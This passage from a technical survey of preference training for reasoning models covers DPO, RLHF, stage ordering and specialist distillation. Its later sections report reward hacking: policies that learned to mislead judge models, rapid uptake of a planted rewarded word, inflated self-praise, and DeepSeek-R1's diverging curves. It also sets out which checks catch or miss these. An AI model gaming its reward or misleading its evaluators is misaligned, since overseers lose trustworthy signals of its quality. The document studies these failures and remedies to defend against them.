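DPO raised the average of these 17 scores by about 2 points at both sizes. The largest gains were in chat and on LiveCodeBench, and both models also improved on the two AIME contests. The smaller model's scores fell on six benchmarks and the larger model's on three. The declines of 0.1 on MMLU and 0.2 on MBPP+ are within the normal variation between repeated tests of the same model. The smaller model's fall from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH is well outside that variation, which is typically only about 0.25 on that benchmark.

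Both models also became worse at following precise instructions. The pairs may have contained little to improve this ability, because the two Qwen models differ less in it than in others, though that doesn't explain the decline. The Qwen models scored 87.4 and 62.3 on IFEval, a gap of 25 points, while the average gap on the ten benchmarks checked was 48. Reinforcement learning that directly rewarded both models for following such instructions more than made up the loss.

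Some of DPO's gains did not last. The larger model's chat score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell back to 69.1 by the end of the longer run, even though a judge was still scoring chat responses. Its PopQA score ended lower than it was after supervised fine-tuning.

In an earlier test on a development version of the smaller model, further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's outputs lowered the average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues present this as delta learning, but it tests the hypothesis less strictly than Geng and colleagues' experiments, because Qwen3 32B, with an average of 83.2, was stronger than the policy. Also, every preferred output came from one model and every rejected output from another, so the policy could have learned any consistent difference in style along with the difference in quality.

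DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. In a separate comparison, the smaller model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. The researchers evaluated each version only once. However, they also found that DPO raised the chance of at least one correct answer in up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem, so it did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

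These results are good evidence that DPO can train on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. They provide less evidence about training on human preferences, because the preferred answer in each pair was the one from the more capable model, not the one a person liked.

### Using preference pairs to shorten traces

Preference pairs can also target the length of the reasoning trace. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a mathematics dataset 16 times. The model could reach more than 90% accuracy with its shorter answers, which took about 2,200 tokens each, but it used an average of about 7,000 tokens per answer.

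The training set included only problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. For each problem, the shortest output became the preferred one and the longest became the rejected one, so each pair differed in length but not in correctness. Leaving out harder problems was meant to preserve the model's tendency to explore when uncertain. Training used about 800 pairs and 50 steps.

The paper introducing Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO) compares several training methods and argues that some learn length preferences poorly because their losses implicitly push the model to imitate the preferred output. LCPO adds a term to offset that push.

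| Method | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| Imitating the shortest output | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| LCPO | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

LCPO cut the average output by 52% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 53% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It got four more MATH-500 problems wrong. Plain DPO cut output by 33% and 37% with almost no drop in accuracy, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on LCPO's new loss function.

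The method works because a program can confirm that the short and long outputs are both correct. In the nervous speaker example, a judge would first have to confirm that the reply after the shorter trace was as good as the reply after the longer one. Otherwise, training could teach the policy to skip the reasoning that made the reply kind.

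## What preference training does to a reasoning model's abilities

Preference training updates the same network that learned to solve mathematics problems and write code, so it can change those skills as well as the style of the answers. Experiments have found that writing a reasoning trace before answering can increase what a model gains from preference training, but some reasoning models performed worse afterward.

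Developers have good reason to train reasoning models on preferences, because reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers carries over poorly to conversation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it averaged 19.9 on four tests of chat and creative writing. A Llama model of the same size that the researchers trained with preference rewards averaged 46.8.

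### Adding a trace to ordinary RLHF

In reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the policy writes a trace and then an answer. An ordinary preference reward model scores only the answer, but the update applies to both the trace and the answer. Each RLMT model has a comparison model that was trained to answer immediately, with the same prompts, reward model and algorithm. The difference between the two shows what the trace adds.

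They started from the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The instruct versions had already been post-trained by their developers. To teach the format, they fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's own reasoning is hidden, so they prompted it to write out a plan before each response. They trained the comparison models on the same responses without the plans. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real users. For DPO, the fine-tuned model wrote the responses in the preference pairs.

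The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 scores run from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Trace | SFT only | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | No | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama base | Yes | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama instruct | No | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
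| Llama instruct | Yes | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen base | No | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen base | Yes | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen instruct | No | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen instruct | Yes | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

After preference training, the model with traces did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The largest gap was 8.2 points, for the Llama instruct model trained with GRPO.

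Some of this advantage existed before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the two base models with traces were ahead by 4.4 and 6.8 points, and GRPO narrowed those leads to 3.3 and 3.7. For the instruct models, GRPO widened the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen. Runs without any fine-tuning on Gemini's responses give the clearest evidence that preference training can make traces useful. Prompting the base models to plan first made them slightly worse, but after GRPO the versions with traces led by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. PPO barely helped the base Qwen model in this setting, raising its average from −20.8 to −19.4.

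Prompting a model to plan is not a substitute for training it to do so. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think before responding, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. Training also changed how the small models planned. After supervised fine-tuning, the small Llama instruct model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order. After GRPO, it more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped related ideas, and revised earlier parts of the plan.

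Language models judged all these benchmarks, so the researchers also ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. The base Llama model trained with traces beat its counterpart on 31 of the 50 prompts (62%). Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so this result supports the benchmark scores only weakly.

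The choice of reward model mattered more than the trace. The base Llama model with traces averaged 35.4 on chat with the usual reward model, 39.0 with a newer version of it, and 14.8 with ArmoRM, a weaker one. The twins without traces averaged 33.1 with the newer version and 8.8 with ArmoRM, so traces helped with every reward model. Giving the reward model the trace as well as the answer lowered the average over all seven benchmarks from 42.1 to 36.4.

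### What the chat gains cost

The same training made the models worse at following precise instructions. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. These are the scores before and after GRPO:

| Starting model | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 50.5 → 36.8 | 56.0 → 36.4 |
| Llama instruct | 70.8 → 61.2 | 72.3 → 57.1 |
| Qwen base | 46.6 → 38.4 | 56.4 → 46.8 |
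| Qwen instruct | 61.6 → 63.0 | 66.4 → 60.1 |

All four models lost more of their ability to follow instructions with reasoning traces than without them. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether an answer followed the kind of instruction tested. DPO caused smaller losses but also smaller gains in chat.

Knowledge also declined in some runs. With the newer reward model, the base Llama model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7 with traces and from 59.7 to 55.6 without. The researchers conclude that a strong reward model can improve chat while maintaining other abilities, which fits most of their tests but not these.

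In mathematics, preference training usually improved scores slightly, but including traces gave no consistent advantage. On MATH-500, GRPO raised the Llama instruct model's score from 40.6 to 45.2 with traces and from 28.8 to 50.6 without them. The Qwen instruct model finished at 65.0 with traces, almost 10 points below its original 74.6. It lost those points during the earlier fine-tuning on Gemini's responses, so a developer who compared only the first and last scores would wrongly attribute the loss to preference training.

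Bhaskar and colleagues also tried to get both kinds of improvement at once by alternating batches of chat prompts with batches of mathematics problems, which a checker scored. Each run lasted 120 steps and started from the base Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. These are the results with traces:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
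| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture kept almost 90% of the gains in mathematics and on WildBench, but only about 40% of the gain on AlpacaEval. Because the runs were equally long, the mixed run saw half as many chat prompts. That probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gain on AlpacaEval, since a separate run on about 4,000 chat prompts and no mathematics scored 48.5 on that benchmark.

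### From short plans to long traces

RLMT allowed outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, but the final Llama model's traces averaged about 260. Traces this short avoid most of the problems that PPO and DPO have with long outputs. They also resemble a writer's outline more than the long search for a solution that RLVR produces.

When the researchers cut the model's traces off before 128 tokens, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, well below the 32.1 of an otherwise identical model that never planned. Pushing the model to write more than 512 tokens raised the average only to 37.5. These results are good evidence that a short plan improves chat, but they don't tell us much about whether preference training preserves long mathematical reasoning, because these models lacked that ability to begin with.

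One run started from a reasoning model, OpenThinker2-7B, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. RLMT raised its average on chat and creative writing from 37.4 to 40.5. The Qwen instruct model, which had no such training, reached 48.3 with the same method. The paper reports only chat and writing scores for the retrained OpenThinker2, so the run doesn't show how RLMT affected its mathematical ability.

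*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has better evidence on long traces. NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with about 800 steps of RLHF on outputs of up to 12,000 tokens. A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the final answers. The prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, yet both skills improved:

| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | 8B: RLHF | 14B: SFT | 14B: RLHF |
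|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

NVIDIA attributes the gain to RLHF making outputs less wordy and repetitive, which helps a model finish a hard problem within its length limit. The scoring encouraged this because the reward model usually gave a low score to the whole unfinished text when an output reached 12,000 tokens before the trace ended. On programming problems, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that can also answer without a trace solved more problems after RLHF while using far fewer reasoning tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from better use of the available length rather than new problem-solving skill.

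A larger reward model also improved reasoning in a separate test, where a 7-billion-parameter policy reached about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME when trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one. For the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, splitting each RLHF batch evenly between the two kinds of output worked best, even on tests that used only traces.

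Instruction-following was again the exception, with losses of 21 and 14 points. NVIDIA attributes these losses to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval and to a reward model that favoured qualities that can conflict with strict instructions.

### When RLHF made a distilled model worse

Many smaller reasoning models learn by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model. *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025), from ByteDance, reports the results of applying RLHF with PPO to such a model, which had 25 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token. Its outputs became much shorter within the first few steps, and their length did not recover in 3,000 steps of training. The reward also dropped sharply, then slowly climbed back, often to above its starting level.

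ByteDance's repair is to change the starting policy by averaging the parameters of several models. It first averages the distilled model with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, in equal parts. It then mixes the result with the pretrained model:

starting policy = α × pretrained model + (1 − α) × averaged fine-tuned model

Suppose one parameter is 0.2 in the pretrained model, 0.4 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.6 in the distilled model. The average of the last two is 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the starting value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The aim is to keep most of the distilled reasoning while restoring some of the pretrained model's general knowledge and stability.

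The table shows three of the nine benchmarks and the average of all nine, after 1,600 steps in the versions with RLHF:

| Version | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, then RLHF | 15.4 | 18.7 | 80.9 | 51.3 |
| Distilled, no RLHF | 34.6 | 17.3 | 77.6 | 53.6 |
| Distilled, then RLHF | 16.0 | 17.7 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| Averaged parameters (α = 0.1), then RLHF | 35.9 | 21.3 | 81.0 | 55.2 |

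RLHF lowered the distilled model's average score by 2.1 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended conversation, the ability RLHF was supposed to improve. The model's score there fell by more than half. Its two mathematics scores hardly changed, even though its outputs became shorter.

The paper attributes the shortening to a mismatch between distilled reasoning habits and the demands of reinforcement learning, which led the model to game the reward with short answers. That doesn't fit well with the early drop in reward, since a policy gaming the reward should have scored higher. PPO's settings may be a better explanation. The value model began as a copy of a reward model and λ was 0.95, and Yuan and colleagues had traced the same kind of collapse to these two faults. Still, averaging the parameters reduced or prevented the collapse without changing those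 settings, so the starting policy matters too. A run that kept the distilled model but pretrained the value model and raised λ would help separate the two causes.

An α of 0.1 gave the best benchmark scores, but outputs lengthened most steadily with α at 0.5 or 0.6. The Arena-Hard score fell to 25.2 at 0.5 and to 11.5 at 0.9. The comparison omits the averaged model before RLHF, so some of that model's lead over the distilled model may come from adding the instruction-tuned model, whose RLHF version was already better at MATH.

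### Preference training before, after or alongside RLVR

Developers who use both kinds of training have to decide which comes first, because each stage can undo some of what the previous one achieved. Current practice varies widely:

| Model | Place of the preference stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Before RLVR | Shorter, cleaner outputs help later stages |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Between RLVR stages | Restores chat quality after instruction training |
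| Rufus-Air | Last | Limits training on the reward that is easiest to game |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | Mixed with RLVR | Preserves reasoning |

NAVER first tried running RLHF after RLVR. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* reports that this slightly reduced the reasoning ability gained from RLVR, and cites a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3. One possible cause is the KL penalty. NAVER used none in RLVR, but in RLHF it applied one with a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times DeepSeek-R1's, to keep the policy near the SFT model. Because the SFT model had not been through RLVR, the penalty would pull the policy back towards weaker reasoning.

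NAVER's solution was to put prompts for both kinds of training in every batch. According to the company, this preserved the gains from both and simplified the process. The argument for mixing is that an update that makes the model worse at mathematics immediately lowers the policy's reward, instead of going unnoticed until the next evaluation. The disadvantage is that the two goals share one training budget, as in RLMT's mixed run. DeepSeek-R1's second round of reinforcement learning also mixed the two, but added the preference rewards only near the end.

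When preference training comes first, later training can restore abilities it weakened. After RLHF, *Nemotron-Cascade* trained on instruction-following, mathematics, code and software engineering. By the end, the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score had recovered from 56.2 to 81.9, well above its level before RLHF. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 93.1 to 89.5, so the later stages undid some of the effect of preference training.

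NVIDIA limited that loss by keeping the reward model involved. A checker that only counts words will give full marks to a bad summary if it is short enough. In the instruction-following stage for models that always write a trace, an answer that broke an instruction therefore earned 0, and any other answer earned

reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's preference score exceeds the average of its group. An average answer that follows the instructions earns 1.5, and one that scores a standard deviation higher earns 1.73. Better writing can raise the reward, but it can never make up for a broken instruction.

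NVIDIA found that instruction-following training before RLHF gave much worse results, but it chose that order for its next model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) explains that RLHF with the new reward model, which writes out its judgement, has a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. Instruction-following training can still harm chat, so it now comes first and RLHF repairs the harm afterwards. The report concludes that no single order suits every model.

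In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon post-trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, with RLHF last. They argue that stages whose rewards are hard to game should come early and that the preference reward should come at the end, where the policy has the least time to exploit it. They acknowledge that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters.

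The losses were nevertheless small. RLHF raised the model's score on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1 for difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing. IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 80.0 to 80.7, while AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75 and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. The RLHF stage was also short, with the released version taken from iteration 29, so these results don't show that longer preference training would do as little harm.

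The prompts also had to be chosen carefully to avoid weakening the model. Training on all the prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data noticeably weakened coding and instruction-following, so Chang and colleagues removed those whose example replies were missing, empty or otherwise unusable, leaving about 76,000 of 112,000. A more varied set, HelpSteer3, was too hard for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. Similarly, leaving mathematics prompts in NVIDIA's RLHF data lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME by about 2%.

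Bhaskar and colleagues, however, got their best chat scores from varied, demanding prompts. Models seem to learn more from harder prompts as long as the reward model can judge the answers. A developer who wants to protect a model's reasoning should probably choose the prompts and the reward model before worrying about the order of the training stages. Nearly all the evidence on order comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways, whereas Amazon and NVIDIA saw abilities rise or fall when they changed the prompts or the reward model.

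### Training specialists and combining them

DeepSeek-AI has stopped asking one policy to learn everything by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. It first trains more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to match them. The single model writes the outputs, and the specialists supply the targets:

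loss = w₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) + … + w_N KL(π ‖ π_N)

Here π is the model in training, π₁ to π_N are the specialists, and the weights reflect each specialist's importance. Suppose that at one point in a proof the model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens, while the mathematics specialist assigns them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence at that token is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Training reduces it by moving the model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

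Distillation from specialist models suits long traces because a 10,000-token output provides 10,000 separate targets, while GRPO would provide one score. DeepSeek-AI compares the full set of next-token probabilities at each position, since estimates based only on the token the model wrote were noisy and often made training unstable. The specialists still have to learn by GRPO, so assigning credit remains difficult in their training, but training one specialist on open-ended requests can't damage another's mathematical ability.

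DeepSeek-AI says the method largely avoids the losses that often occur when developers mix rewards in one run or average the parameters of separate models, as ByteDance did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses a similar method to recover abilities that declined during earlier stages, but NVIDIA applies it before RLHF, so it can't repair any harm that RLHF does.

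## Reward hacking: how it shows and how to limit it

When a policy trains against a reward model, the score and the real quality of the answers usually rise together at first. Later the score keeps rising while the quality levels off and then falls, because the policy has started to exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Why a learned score stops helping

Measuring overoptimisation directly is expensive because people would have to rate outputs throughout many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

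They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Both times the gold score rose and then fell. With PPO, the gain in gold score followed this formula:

gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (β is not the KL coefficient). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at about 1.5 when d is 7.4, drops to 0.9 when d is 15, and reaches zero when d is about 20. Under this formula, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the constants.

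Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the peak was higher and came later. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

Part of the problem is noise. If the score is the true quality plus a random error, selecting high scores also favours errors that raise the score. When the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality, only 80% of a rise in score reflects better quality. Such noise can shrink the gain but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep raising the score after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short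 one would have been better.

More preference data postpones the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as choosing among responses whose quality follows a bell curve. They prove that the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. With p set to 1, the logarithm is 11.8 for the 66,000 pairs behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model. Ten times as many pairs would make it 14.1 and raise the limit by only 9%.

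Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, fit this slow growth well. The square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth itself.

A developer can't directly use that logarithm as a KL limit for PPO. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished outputs rather than training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Long traces make the mismatch worse. At a KL divergence of 0.05 per token, a 20,000-token trace has a total divergence of 1,000, much of which may be unrelated to anything the reward model scores.

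DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits the win rates, judged by GPT-4, of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

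### Whether reasoning makes it worse

A reasoning trace gives the policy room to plan an answer, and that could include planning whatever the reward model overvalues. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by planting a flaw. They trained their base Llama models with GRPO again, with and without traces, and added 6.81 points to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". That is half a standard deviation of the reward. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the word:

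| Training step | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

Both models ended up using "absolutely" almost every time, but the one with traces reached that rate about 30 steps sooner, despite being less likely to use the word at the start. GRPO can reinforce a word only if some output in the group contains it, and at the initial rates a group of eight had an 8% chance of containing "absolutely" with traces and a 22% chance without them. Perhaps the trace can include an intention to use the word, which the update also reinforces. This is one comparison with a very simple flaw, so it is suggestive evidence that reasoning speeds up reward hacking, but no evidence that it makes the final result worse.

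The researchers also looked for habits that the ordinary reward model might have encouraged. They compared answers to the AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench prompts before and after GRPO:

| Average change after GRPO | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers that close with an offer, such as "Would you like to hear more?" | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
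| Answers with self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response" | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The model with traces added fewer bullet points and more self-praise. Some of these changes may not be reward hacking, since an extra 170 words may contain useful detail. Self-praise is the most suspicious because it gives the user no information about the subject, and it is harder to notice than a page full of bullet points.

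A reward that depends on the reasoning trace gives the model more ways to exploit it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey, lists reasoning that never solves the problem, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached by faulty logic. One cause is adding up the scores of individual steps. A trace with four steps scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 totals 2.8 and beats a sound trace with three steps at 0.9, which totals 2.7. One remedy in the survey is to score each trace by its worst step, which gives the first trace 0.1 and the second 0.9.

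### What happened to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* reports signs of reward hacking in DeepSeek-AI's training. During one run, the helpfulness reward model's score rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. A reward model can still have other errors when preference pairs are matched for length and only the answer is scored.

To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. If each step used 512 outputs, as in the first round, the preference reward models scored at most about 205,000 outputs, less than 4% of the number scored with rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

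The evidence is a chart of two diverging curves, and reward hacking is only one possible explanation. The answers to general requests may really have become more helpful while training on them interfered with programming skill. Human ratings of those answers would have helped to distinguish these explanations. A time limit makes sense either way, but the right length probably differs between models, since NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade improved at programming over about 800 steps of RLHF.

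### Similar judges, very different policies

A judge that reasons before scoring should be harder to exploit than one that scores immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a setup like Gao's. The open model gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge, rating outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings, some giving a rating immediately and others reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

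Each small judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO. The policies were conventional models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that answered without a trace, in at most 2,048 tokens. The table compares each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, with the reference judge's view of the resulting policies:

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's view of the policies |
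|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Much worse by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Much worse by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Low by the end |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the next two |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
| 4B, full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |

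The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with them ended up at opposite extremes. A few rare errors can matter more than average agreement because training reinforces responses that exploit them. Training scores were no better a guide, since nearly every policy eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from its own judge. A larger non-reasoning judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

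The reasoning judges were less successful than they first appeared. The scores of the policies trained with them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering better. The Llama policy did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The reference judge's prompt already contained a warning about outputs written to win a high score, and several rewrites of the prompt to target this trick did not help.

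The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 judging, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. NVIDIA and Amazon both used versions of Arena-Hard to show that RLHF had improved their models' chat. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence unless someone has also read the answers, though their results may well be genuine.

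Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once policies could manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Four years later, a model with 8 billion parameters manipulated one. It did not have to intend to deceive, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well. The experiment does not show whether policies that reason would find such tricks sooner, though the "absolutely" test gives some reason to expect that they would.

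### How well the remedies work

An **independent judge** is the easiest check to run. The reference judge detected every policy that had exploited a non-reasoning judge, but neither it nor GPT-4.1 detected the later trick. Both models come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have detected it. Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges and prompts together, and updating them as new tricks appear.

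Human spot checks caught what both judges missed, and they don't have to be large. If a trick appears in 5% of outputs, someone who reads 100 of them has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. For a trick in 1% of outputs, the chance is 63%. The reader still has to recognise the trick, which is easier when the text is strange than when its tone is slightly inflated.

DeepSeek-AI detected reward hacking with **held-out reasoning tests**. These tests are hard to fool because a program checks the answers, but they only detect damage to reasoning. They would have missed the collapse in chat quality of ByteDance's distilled model, for example.

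**Output length** is easy to track but hard to interpret. Outputs from both of Bhaskar's models grew by about the same amount, so comparing their lengths would not have shown which model had learned more self-praise. If outputs suddenly shorten in the first steps, the cause may be a badly initialised value model rather than reward hacking. Where length is the problem, comparing lengths within each group worked well for NVIDIA.

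**Early stopping** is a direct response to Gao's curves, but it needs a measure other than the training score to locate the peak. It would have worked for the policies trained with non-reasoning judges. With the best reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings kept rising, so a rule based on them would never have stopped the run. A fixed limit like DeepSeek-AI's doesn't depend on any judge, but it may end training too early or too late.

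The evidence for a **stronger KL penalty** is mixed. In OpenAI's tests for InstructGPT, a small penalty worked better than none. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at a given distance from the starting policy the score was the same with or without it. They caution that other settings could change this result. Liu and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and reward hacking occurred at every value they tried.

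The "absolutely" test helps explain why a penalty can fail. Increasing the word's use from 1% of outputs to all of them requires a KL divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bhaskar and colleagues used in their main runs, the penalty would subtract 0.0046 points if it were part of the reward, as in PPO, while the word adds 6.81. Even with a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would subtract only 0.46. A KL penalty can prevent large changes to the policy, but many exploits require only a small one. A coefficient large enough to stop them would penalize long traces very heavily.

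**Retraining the reward model** during the run addresses the cause more directly, because the new model learns from the policy's current outputs. If developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, Gao's formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. In the earlier example, where d is 7.4, four stages would raise the gain from 1.5 to 3.5. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated training.

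Each refresh also needs enough new labels. In the same experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, regardless of model size. Using four times as much data improved them, but training on the same data four times did not.

### A checklist for training runs

The training score alone isn't enough to detect reward hacking, so most of these signs come from other measurements. Several have more than one possible cause, and reading a sample of outputs is a sensible first step in investigating any of them.

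| Sign to watch | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while an independent judge's rating falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Go back to the version with the best independent rating, then refresh the reward model with pairs from recent outputs |
| The training score and the independent rating both jump suddenly | The policy has found a trick that fools both judges | Have people read about 100 outputs, and add a judge from a different developer |
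| Mathematics or programming scores fall on held-out tests | Reward hacking, or interference from training on general requests | Use fewer preference steps, and mix in problems with checkable answers |
| Answers get longer, but people don't prefer them | The reward model favours length | Balance lengths in the preference pairs, and compare lengths within each group |
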